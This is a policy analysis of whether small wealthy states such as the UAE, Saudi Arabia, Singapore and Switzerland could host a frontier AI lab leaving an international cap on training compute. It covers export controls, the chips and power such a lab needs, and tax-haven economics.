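# Small and wealthy states as possible hosts for AI labs outside an international agreement

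## The question, and what an agreement would leave open

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and nearly all such companies are based in the United States or China. Since 2023 researchers and campaigners have proposed international agreements to limit what these companies may train, mostly because they fear systems that people cannot control or that criminals could use to cause mass harm. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a company that disliked the terms could ask to work in a state that had not joined, called a non-party. A non-party that lets a frontier developer build or train models on its territory is a host state outside the agreement.

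The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Switzerland are plausible hosts. Nobody has documented a lab moving anywhere to escape an agreement of this kind, so any judgement has to rest on weaker evidence: the chip rules that governments apply now, moves that companies made for other reasons, and older havens such as those for bank deposits. There are only proposals for what an agreement would contain.

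### A cap and a joint project

A cap forbids anyone in the member states to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Drafters like this measure because more computation in training tends to give a more capable model, and because the chips that do the work are physical objects inspectors can find and count. They disagree widely about where to set the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists thresholds from 10²¹ FLOP, proposed by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵, proposed by the campaign group PauseAI. In some of these schemes, a developer who crosses the threshold faces audits rather than a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,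 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that wants a halt to work on superhuman AI, would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 exceeded that level about fourfold.

In a joint project, the members build the most capable models together in one institution and promise not to build them anywhere else. Miotti and Wasil have also proposed a "Multinational AGI Consortium" with the sole right to develop models above 10²⁴ operations. Scholefield and colleagues describe a version by Tolga Bilge that reserves development above 10²³ operations for a joint laboratory and bans it for everyone, including the laboratory, above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

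Under a cap on training computation, a lab with a willing host could train above the cap there and sell access over the network, including to customers in member states unless their governments block it. Anyone with a copy of the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up the finished model, can run it. At the lower caps, the lab would not need many chips. One Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, does perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a thousand of them would pass 10²⁴ operations in about a month. Passing 10²⁶ in the same time would take a hundred thousand. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability every year, which is why most drafters want regular reviews of the threshold.

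A lab's departure also harms the states that joined the agreement. A government holds its own companies back because it believes other governments are doing the same. Once one lab has left and prospered, that belief weakens, and every company still covered by the agreement can threaten to leave too.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They estimate that a US-Chinese deal without enforcement elsewhere would hold until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. This second estimate is for a developer that still has to learn what the leaders know. A leading lab that moved to a country outside the deal would bring that knowledge with it, so the deal would probably hold for less time, provided the lab could get chips.

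A joint project is vulnerable to losing people and money to a lab outside it. Its members want the best researchers to have no comparable employer elsewhere, but a host state gives those who dislike working for a consortium of governments an alternative. A half-hearted member could also hedge by having its sovereign fund, a state-owned investment fund, buy a stake in the outside lab while its diplomats continued to support the project publicly.

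The parties might be able to ignore a lab outside the agreement if it were cut off from chips and its largest markets, because it might fall behind within a year or two. That depends on how effective the cutoff is, and at present the means of imposing one are mostly American export controls.

### What is in force in December 2026

No binding international limit on frontier AI development appears to be in force as of early December 2026, and no country with a leading lab is publicly negotiating one.

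The closest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit AI training. By September 2026 it had not entered into force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, and had one, from the European Union, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian report. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan had signed. A signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but only ratification makes it a party. A frontier AI agreement could stall in the same way, and a state could then get credit for signing while legally remaining a non-party for years.

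The EU's AI Act is binding, but only for the EU market. According to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*, developers of general-purpose models who want to operate there must document their models for regulators and publish summaries of their training data, and models that pose systemic risks face closer oversight. The Act sets the threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, and crossing it brings duties but not a ban. The Act's duties depend on where a developer's customers are, so a lab that moved to Abu Dhabi but kept selling in Germany would still have to meet them.

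There has been little movement at the United Nations. In September, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). In November, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to continue talks on autonomous weapons until 2028 (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Later that month, a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 for a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussing non-military AI, over American and European objections (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Russian state media reported that Russia wrote the draft (Sputnik, *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative*, 2026). Even if the full Assembly adopts the resolution,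 it will not bind states.

In late September 2026, the heads of leading US AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it provides for internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight, and has no legal force. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the administration was considering whether to make it binding. On 3 December, officials met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) and agreed dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists: an internal team and an external auditor by the end of December, minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and, if all goes to plan, a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance by the same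 day. The reported terms don't limit the size of a training run. Because the accord has no legal force, a signatory could stop complying without relocating.

The other arrangement is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between Washington and Beijing, which started in September, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent added that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military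 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, reprinting Reuters). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further, but it is a weak source and its claim is unconfirmed. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

So labs today have no agreement to escape. As long as the United States stays outside any international limit, an American lab can avoid that limit most conveniently by staying in the United States. A small host becomes relevant only once the United States, and probably China as well, has joined an agreement.

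### Office, capacity, transfer

News that an AI company is "coming to" Singapore or Abu Dhabi can mean very different things. Often the company is opening a regional office with sales, legal and government relations staff, and sometimes a research team, while the model weights and decision-making remain in its home country. Such an office is evidence that staff can get visas and that the government is friendly, but of little else.

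Renting data-centre capacity matters more and is much easier to mistake for relocation. The company runs its models, or even trains them, in a data centre in the host country, but the company itself stays where it was. An American lab that rents a gigawatt of capacity abroad is still an American company whose directors answer to American courts, and somebody else usually owns the building.

In a real transfer, the company moves its legal seat, the staff who know how to train a frontier model, the weights and the training runs. Anything it leaves behind gives the old home state leverage over it. For example, the United States would still have leverage over a lab that moved its legal seat to Zurich but kept its chips in Texas.

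Which of these would count as an escape depends on how the agreement is drafted. If the cap covers only training on members' soil, the lab can rent computing capacity in a country outside the agreement without relocating. If members also bind their own companies wherever they train, renting doesn't help, and the lab has to move its legal seat. Members could go further and bind their own citizens, as US rules have done since 2022 for Americans who help China make advanced chips. Many of the lab's engineers would then break their home country's law by going with it. Competent drafters would presumably choose the wide version, so the main concern is the full transfer, which has no precedent.

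### How export controls work

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled item to a named destination or user. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the licensing system. It decides which AI chips to control largely by their total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The October 2023 rule set the main threshold at 4,800, and the H100 chip scores nearly 16,000.

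Whether a controlled chip needs a licence depends on its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it. BIS sorts destination countries into lettered groups. The 2023 rule required licences for chips bound for several groups of countries of concern, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but not for Switzerland or Singapore, which are in groups of friendlier countries. An exporter who needs a licence applies to BIS, which consults the Defense, State and Energy departments before it approves or refuses the application. Approval can carry conditions on how the buyer guards the chips and who may use them. Officials can also use licensing to limit how advanced a chip a country can buy. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the best that China could buy under licence.

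Being grouped with friendly states gives a country no lasting protection from chip export controls. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a reposted news story, chips for Singapore and four other states have also needed licences since November 2026, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. The Commerce Department announced the rule on a Monday, and it took effect that Thursday.

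The Entity List restricts exports to named parties rather than to places. BIS adds a company, an institute or a person whose conduct it judges contrary to US security or foreign policy, and suppliers then need a licence, which is usually refused, to send that party the items the listing covers. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms maker, was added in 2019. The list might well be the more practical tool against a lab that had moved, since Washington could cut off the lab's supply of hardware without a dispute over every data centre in the host country.

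Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, and many reach their buyers without entering the United States. US law applies to them through the foreign direct product rule. For specified destinations or buyers, the rule covers an item made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the plant that made it depends on American equipment. An Nvidia chip designed in California with American software and etched in Taiwan with American machines meets the test on several grounds. The control also applies to resale, so a trader may need a US licence to sell the chip from one foreign country to another. A Taiwanese manufacturer that refused to comply would risk losing its own supply of American tools.

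The licensing system has gaps. Licences govern shipments, so for years customers abroad could lawfully use chips remotely even if they could not lawfully buy them. The November rule was meant to stop Chinese firms from doing this. Refusing a licence also does not stop chips that are already installed, so a host that stocked up early could keep running them for some time, but could not replace them. The United States built these controls mainly to slow China down, so using them to enforce an AI agreement would be new, although the legal tools would be the same.

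### The departing lab

Suppose the United States and China have led an agreement that caps AI training. The cap takes effect in a year, and the next model from one American frontier developer, the departing lab, would exceed it many times over. The lab's managers think the cap is a mistake, or they think it will ruin them. The lab writes to the governments of the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Switzerland, none of which has joined the agreement. It asks each for a legal seat, residence for its key staff and their families, chips and power to train above the cap, and an assurance that the government will not sign the agreement the year after.

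Under rules like those of November 2026, an American company can bring chips to Singapore without a licence because it is American. It would presumably lose this exemption if it moved its headquarters there, a problem with the request that the managers may notice late.

Whether any of the four governments would agree to host a lab, and could keep its word, depends on its ability, its motive and its exposure to pressure. A state is able to host the lab if it can supply the chips, electricity, money and living conditions the lab needs, soon enough for the lab to stay near the frontier. An able state may still lack the motive, because it prefers the goodwill of Washington and Beijing or shares their fears about the technology. Its exposure depends on what the major powers could withhold or damage if it went ahead, such as chip licences, security guarantees and access to banks, and on how quickly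 it would feel the effects. The government would have to withstand this pressure for at least as long as the lab needs to train its model and put it to use.

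## What a frontier lab would need from a host state

A departing lab would need chips, electricity, capital, staff, legal protection, physical security and customers. It has most of these at home, so a host would have to replace whatever the lab would lose by leaving. The figures below describe labs that have not moved. They come mainly from chip specifications, chip sales to the Gulf that the United States has approved, and the IPO prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026.

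### Chips for one training run

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, and to Humain, its Saudi counterpart. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, according to EnterpriseAM, a business news service. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that this many chips would fill a 100 MW data centre, which works out at about 2.9 kW per chip. The chip itself draws 1.4 kW, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, and the rest goes to other processors, networking, cooling and losses. At 100 MW for every 35,000 chips, a gigawatt would run about 350,000.

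The time a training run takes follows from a simple formula:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)

Nvidia's specification for a rack of 72 chips gives 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 5 × 10¹⁵ per chip. That figure assumes that half the numbers in the calculation are zeros the chip can skip, which is rarely true in training. Verda, which rents out these chips, gives 2.5 × 10¹⁵ per chip without that assumption, which is the better figure for training. A well-run lab might achieve 35 per cent of that speed, because chips also spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

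A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 189 days with 35,000 chips and about 19 days with 350,000. That is roughly the size of the run for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known as of July 2026 to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

Grok 4 came out in 2025, and newer models have probably used more computation. Labs rarely publish these numbers now, so the estimates are informal, and no lab has confirmed the two given here. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, assuming 300 MW of older chips working on 8-bit numbers for three months at 40 per cent of top speed. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, from the same forum, gives the same figure for 2026 and projects 2 × 10²⁸ for 2028.

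| Operations in the run | Number format | Share of top speed | Days with 35,000 chips (100 MW) | Days with 350,000 chips (1 GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 16-bit | 35% | 189 | 19 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 16-bit | 15% | 441 | 44 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 8-bit | 35% | 94 | 9 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 16-bit | 35% | 491 | 49 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 8-bit | 35% | 246 | 25 |
| 2 × 10²⁸ | 8-bit | 35% | 3,780 | 378 |

The 15 per cent in the second row is the low end of the range that *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses for ordinary training, though that range is for an older chip with slower connections. A GB300 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which the LessWrong calculation treats as the likely standard for new models.

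A lab can tolerate a somewhat slow training run. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. But if a run took 491 days, better chips and methods would probably overtake the model before it was finished.

The amount of compute a lab would need depends mostly on where the agreement sets its cap. The same 35,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, in about nine hours, and 10²⁵ in under four days. So a host with a single 100 MW site could easily help a lab break a strict cap, and the lab might not need anything bigger if everyone else obeyed the cap. If the cap were near the present frontier, the lab would need closer to a gigawatt.

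### Everything else the chips are for

Final training runs use a small part of a lab's computing power. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only 9.6 per cent of it on final runs for released models. For two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, explained that a lab wants to be sure of its method before committing to a long and costly run.

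These percentages measure spending. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs would account for a larger share of operations than of spending. For a host, spending is the more useful measure because it roughly tracks how many chips the lab occupies and for how long.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, also uses chips inefficiently. Much of the time is spent producing attempts, and Denain and Wu assume that chips then reach at most 20 per cent of their top speed. If a fifth of the operations in the run of 5 × 10²⁶ were reinforcement learning at 10 per cent of top speed, the 35,000 chips would need about 283 days instead of 189.

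The best recent figures for a whole company are Anthropic's. It spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that serving paying customers took at most 27 per cent of this and free use of Claude up to about 7 per cent. At least 66 per cent went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. The prospectus doesn't give separate figures for these. A year earlier, serving paying customers had taken up to 44 per cent. Anthropic says it has consistently had more demand than it could serve, so with more chips it might well have given customers a bigger share.

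Combining the two sources gives a rough estimate that final runs would take 6 to 15 per cent of a lab's compute, though the figures come from different companies and years. At 10 per cent, a lab that wanted one run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations a year would need about 180,000 GB300s in total, drawing a little over 500 MW. For a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations on 8-bit numbers, it would need about 235,000 chips and 670 MW.

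The leading labs have more than that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and that an internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic at 1.4 GW. Outside forecasters expected each to reach 5 or 6 GW by the end of 2026. Measured by power, 35,000 GB300s are about 5 per cent of what OpenAI had a year ago.

The departing lab could get by with less for a while. If it wanted one model above the cap and already knew how to train it, it could put off most of its experiments and turn customers away until the run ended. It would then have a good model, but little research under way towards the next one.

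### Replacing the chips

A host would also need a steady supply of replacement chips. Anthropic leases Google-designed chips from the American chipmaker Broadcom for five years at a time, which suggests that both companies expect the chips to remain useful for roughly that long. If so, a host with 350,000 chips would need about 70,000 new ones a year to maintain its capacity. Chips also lose value before they fail, because new AI chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI.

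The lab needs a first delivery of chips and some confidence that later ones will arrive, and money alone can't secure either. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, but Just Security reports that only a first batch had reached it by July 2026. Switching to AMD or Qualcomm wouldn't help, because their chips need the same US approvals, as EnterpriseAM notes. The departing lab couldn't count on Chinese chips, the obvious alternative, because China has also signed the agreement in this scenario.

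### Electricity

A gigawatt of chips running all year would use nearly 9 terawatt-hours. The supply has to be steady and ready in time. According to Just Security, connecting a 100 MW data centre in the UAE took about 22 months before the war with Iran began, slightly less than the two years typical in the United States. The departing lab has one year before the cap takes effect, so unless it accepts a long gap in training, it needs a state where the data centre is already built or nearly finished.

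Money helps more with power and data center space than with chips. The lab can outbid other tenants for existing space, or pay for gas turbines on the site, as xAI did in Memphis. It can also split a training run between several smaller sites, though this is less efficient. But a host with no spare grid capacity would have to take power from other users or build new plants, and a large power station takes more than a year to build however much the lab pays.

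### Capital

OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 GW. That implies around $13 billion a year per gigawatt, and its planned $50 billion for 2026 gives a similar rate. A leading lab could pay for a gigawatt itself for some time. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, which would cover a gigawatt for about ten years. But much of that money is presumably in American banks, and the US government could order them to freeze it.

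A departing lab would also remain bound by its existing contracts. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the contracts, Anthropic can cancel most of them only if the supplier fails to deliver or breaks the contract. It owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses their computers. A lab in this position would either keep paying for American data centres it could no longer use, or default and face lawsuits wherever it held assets, with some of its shareholders among the creditors.

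Capital is the easiest requirement for a rich state to meet. A sovereign fund could cover the running costs of a gigawatt of computing capacity without anyone else's permission, but it would be much less willing to pay off a lab's debts to Amazon.

### Staff and visas

Mint reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million over twelve months. Its revenue was $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which implies more than 5,000 staff. A much smaller group could rebuild the lab elsewhere, but it would have to include the people who know how to run very large training jobs, and they have plenty of other offers.

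A small state can quickly issue residence permits to a lab's staff and their families. This matters most to staff whose right to live in the United States is insecure. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". The United States also charges $100,000 for certain new H-1B petitions, which employers file to bring in skilled foreign workers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*.

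However, the same article cites a count of only 219 people approved for H-1B visas at Anthropic between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years. Some others will hold different visas, but the number is small compared with the total staff. Most of the engineers can probably stay in the United States if they like, so a host would have to persuade them to leave. High pay would win over some, but others would refuse because they agree with the cap, have a spouse with a career in California, or don't want to break American law. Their shares would also be worth much less if the US government halted trading in them.

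### Legal protection

The lab needs courts that will treat it as a local company and won't automatically enforce orders from its former home country. It also needs protection from the host state, because an official who could enter the data centre could copy the model weights. The lab might later win compensation in arbitration, but that wouldn't undo the copying.

At least one state has agreed to keep out of a building on its own soil. Since 2019 Estonia has kept copies of government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, and EnterpriseAM reports that Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonian approval. In this arrangement, often called a data embassy, the host consents to another state's law applying at the site. But Estonia is a friendly government storing its own records, and a company training a model that the major powers had banned would be asking for much more.

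The lab would also need to move its model weights to the host state. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico, says that the US Commerce Department lifted export restrictions on two Anthropic models in late June 2026. Washington has therefore already treated AI models as subject to export restrictions. If a similar restriction covered the departing lab's weights, the lab would have to break the law to take them or start again from what its staff remembered.

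Money can pay for good lawyers and a special statute. It can't stop a later government from repealing the statute.

### Physical security

A lab could easily pay to guard a data centre against intruders, which is cheap by the industry's standards. Security consultants cited by EnterpriseAM put the cost of fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers at $5–20 million, and advanced security at up to 5 per cent of construction costs.

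A frontier lab would depend on its host state for protection from air attacks, because it couldn't buy an air defence system itself. Attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centre zones in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of the zones. A lab can protect its weights by storing copies elsewhere, but it can't protect a training run that way if most of its chips are in one place. To be secure enough, the lab would need a host that nobody attacks, or one with allies willing to defend it. A lab outside an agreement might have neither, particularly if the host's ally is the United States.

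Foreign intelligence services would also want to steal the lab's model weights, and the lab would no longer have American agencies helping to protect them. It could hire good security staff, but probably no company can keep out a determined major power by itself.

### Customers

Anthropic's $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 easily covered its compute bill. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, and the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue. Anthropic's customers include more than half of the Fortune 500. Many customers buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

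None of the four possible hosts has a home market that could replace the lab's customers in member states. If the members of the agreement blocked the lab's services, it would lose most of its income within weeks. It could still sell to other non-parties, and some buyers in member states would find ways around the block, though probably not the large companies that bring in most of the money. A sovereign fund could cover the losses for several years, but the lab would then depend on a single government for its income.

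### Seat, staff and compute in three states

No single host has to supply all of this. The lab could register in Zurich, house its researchers in Singapore and train its models in Abu Dhabi. Each government would then have a different kind of power over it.

Switzerland could freeze the company's accounts and order its directors to stop. Such orders would mostly go through the courts and would be weak if the lab kept little in the country. A legal seat can involve very little physical presence. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists a Delaware incorporation and a San Francisco office address, which Mint identifies as a mail drop used by start-ups. Singapore could cancel residence permits, which would disrupt the work for some months while the researchers moved. The UAE could cut off the power the same day. It could also seize the newest weights, since they have to be on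 the chips during training.

The United States would also have leverage over the lab, despite hosting none of its compute. It controls the supply of replacement chips, and it may have power over the data centre's operator. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), and mostly from American companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that these companies can probably tell from billing and technical data whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute it has used, and that they could cut the customer off. If Microsoft ran the site in Abu Dhabi, Washington could order it to cut off the lab. The departing lab would therefore want a local operator with no American owner.

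Labs already spread across countries to some extent for ordinary business reasons. TNOnline's Brazilian report *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema* says that most of Anthropic's data centres are in the United States, but that it is expanding abroad, partly to depend less on the country. Anthropic also warned investors that export controls could limit where it builds, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026).

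Splitting a lab's legal seat, staff and compute among three states makes each host's task easier, since Switzerland would not have to supply a gigawatt of power and Abu Dhabi would not have to attract every researcher. It also gives the major powers three governments to pressure instead of one. If the lab lost its legal seat, it could register elsewhere within weeks, and it could move its staff within months. Replacing the compute might take two years, so the major powers would probably put the most pressure on the state hosting the chips.

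## What a small state gains and risks by staying outside

The state that hosts the chips would face most of the pressure, so its government would want a good reason to take them. No government has yet had to make this choice over a frontier lab, so the evidence in this section comes from economic theory and from tax havens. The dollar figures for hosting are invented and only show how the parts of the decision fit together.

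### The host's decision

Staying outside the agreement and hosting a lab pays when

G > B + p × L

G is the state's yearly gain from hosting, in income, security and status. B is what membership of the agreement would be worth to it each year. p is the chance that the major powers punish it in any given year, and L is the loss it would suffer if they did.

Suppose G is $3 billion, L is $40 billion and B is zero. Hosting is then worthwhile as long as p is below 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5 per cent. For scale, $3 billion is a little under a quarter of what OpenAI appears to pay each year for a gigawatt of computing capacity. A host would keep only part of such a payment, because much of it goes on chips made elsewhere.

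| Yearly gain from hosting (G) | Yearly benefit of membership (B) | Cost of punishment (L) | Break-even chance of punishment per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3bn | 0 | $40bn | 7.5% |
| $6bn | 0 | $40bn | 15% |
| $3bn | $2bn | $40bn | 2.5% |
| $3bn | 0 | $10bn | 30% |
| $3bn | 0 | $100bn | 3% |
| $3bn | $3bn | any | hosting never pays |

If punishment comes once and ends the hosting, the state breaks even at a 7.5 per cent annual chance of punishment, however many years it plans ahead. At that rate, the chance of being punished within ten years is 54 per cent, so a government could expect to be punished eventually and still think the deal worthwhile.

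Membership benefits can strongly influence a state's decision to join, but the only ones that count are those it can get only by joining, such as a reliable supply of chips or a say in the rules. If the agreement makes the world safer, non-parties are safer too, so that benefit gives them no reason to join. Drafters are therefore interested in trade rules against non-parties.

Harsher sanctions are a less believable threat because they also hurt the country that imposes them. A 5 per cent chance of losing $40 billion costs the host $2 billion a year on average, while a 70 per cent chance of losing $5 billion costs it $3.5 billion. Only the smaller, more likely punishment would deter a host that gains $3 billion.

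Security and status are hard to value in money, and security could be either a gain or a risk. A government might think that hosting an important lab gives a powerful ally a reason to defend the country. But the lab would also be a target, and the ally might be the country the lab had fled.

If the major powers warn the host before punishing it, the host can also collect the income until then and send the lab away. In that case p is only the chance that punishment comes too soon for the host to back down. This makes hosting much safer for the state, but a host that gives in at the first warning is of little use to the lab.

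### Why small states undercut large ones

Economists have studied a similar decision in taxation. *Jeux Sans Frontieres* (Kanbur and Keen, 1993) models two countries that share a border and are equally long, but one has more people. *International Commodity-Tax Competition and Asymmetric Producer Prices* (Yaşar, 2025) restates and extends that model. Everyone buys one unit of the same product, which costs the same in both countries before tax. People can shop across the border if they pay to travel. Each government sets its sales tax to raise as much revenue as it can, knowing that the other is doing the same.

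The taxes then settle at

small country's tax = δ(1 + 2θ) ÷ 3

large country's tax = δ(2 + θ) ÷ 3

where δ is the cost of a return trip to the border from the far end of either country, and θ is the small country's population divided by the large one's.

Suppose a small country has 1 million people, a large one has 10 million, and the travel cost is $30. The small country charges $12 and the large one $21. Three million people from the large country cross the border to save money, and the small country collects $48 million. If both countries charged $21, nobody would cross and the small country would collect $21 million.

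The small country gains more from cutting its tax because it has little domestic revenue to lose and many foreign shoppers to attract. If both countries start at $21 and the small one cuts its tax by a dollar, it loses $1 million on its own shoppers but attracts about 333,000 foreign ones who pay $20 each, or $6.7 million in total. If the large country makes the same cut instead, it loses $10 million on its own shoppers and gains only about $0.7 million from foreign ones.

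A state with no frontier developers can reject a cap on training without freeing any labs of its own. The United States, by contrast, could hardly exempt one lab from the cap without the others demanding the same treatment. It also has far more people working in the industry and far more rivals watching.

Kanbur and Keen also found that the small country loses if both countries adopt a common tax anywhere between their two rates, but both gain from a minimum tax in that range. With a minimum of $15 in the example above, the large country would raise its own tax to $22.50. The small country would then collect $52.5 million instead of $48 million, and the large one about $169 million instead of $147 million. A small state might therefore accept minimum AI standards for every country more readily than identical rules, since it could still compete for labs on taxes and visas.

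The rule that small states undercut large ones has exceptions. Agrawal, Bagh and Mardan (2025) show in *Sensitivity versus size* that it can fail when more than two jurisdictions compete and their populations are unevenly spread. Among US counties that set a higher sales tax than all their neighbours, only 16 per cent also had the largest population. Yaşar finds that shoppers can travel from the small country to the large one if the product costs enough more to make in the small country. By the same logic, a state that could offer a lab only expensive power and delayed chips probably couldn't make up for it with lax rules.

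### Which countries become tax havens

If undercutting is so attractive for small states, it is odd that more of them don't become tax havens. Only about 15 per cent of countries are havens. *Which countries become tax havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2009) examines what sets them apart. It compares a list of 41 havens from earlier research with 2004 data on the quality of government. The data covered 209 countries and territories, including 33 of the havens.

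The governance index averages scores for political voice and accountability, stability, effective administration, the rule of law and control of corruption. The world average is about zero, and most countries fall within one point of it. Havens averaged 0.73 and other countries −0.13.

Havens also tend to be small and rich, so the gap could just reflect wealth. Dharmapala and Hines tested this with a probit regression, which estimates how each of several characteristics affects the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. After they accounted for income, population, distance from the main capital-exporting regions and several other factors, better-governed countries were still more likely to be havens. For a typical country with fewer than a million people, the chance of being a haven was 26 per cent if it was governed about as well as Brazil and 61 per cent if governed about as well as Portugal.

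Those two percentages come from only 56 small countries and territories, and the result has borderline statistical significance. The link across the full sample is firmer. But almost no country became a haven or stopped being one during the period with good data, so the study can't establish whether haven status or better government came first. Haven business may have helped to pay for the better government. The method also treats Switzerland and Montserrat as the same kind of place.

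Dharmapala and Hines suggest that only well-governed countries can convince investors that the state won't seize their investment or raise taxes once the money has arrived. American firms' investments abroad in 2005 fit this explanation. In the better-governed half of 55 countries, a tax rate one percentage point lower was associated with about 6 per cent more American investment, while in the other half lower taxes made no detectable difference.

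A frontier lab would need such a promise even more than an ordinary investor, because the state could copy its model weights and seize its chips. On this evidence, the small states best able to attract a lab are respectable ones with good courts. These states also tend to have the most to lose from a dispute with the United States.

Singapore and Switzerland are on the list of havens, while the UAE and Saudi Arabia are not. The havens' oil, gas, coal and metals were worth about $100 per person on average, compared with $2,700 elsewhere, although the haven figure covers only 14 places. A Gulf state with oil money could offer chips and power that a typical haven can't, so a lab that badly needed them might care less about weaker courts.

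Being a tax haven has generally paid well. Dharmapala and Hines cite earlier work by Hines, which found that tax haven economies grew by 3.3 per cent per person a year between 1982 and 1999, compared with 1.4 per cent for the world. According to Laffitte's *The Market for Tax Havens*, a trust in the Cayman Islands costs $500 to register and $500 a year after that. These fees are small, but the offshore sector as a whole provided 33 per cent of the territory's tax revenue in 2020.

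### Where the comparison breaks down

A company can move profits to a tax haven without moving its factory. For example, its subsidiary in the haven can lend money to the factory in a high-tax country, and the interest payments shift taxable income to the haven. A lab training a model above the cap needs a large building, a power connection and tens of thousands of imported chips. Foreign governments would probably notice these before training began, and could withhold the chips. The early notice and the ability to withhold chips both make p higher for a lab's host than for a tax haven.

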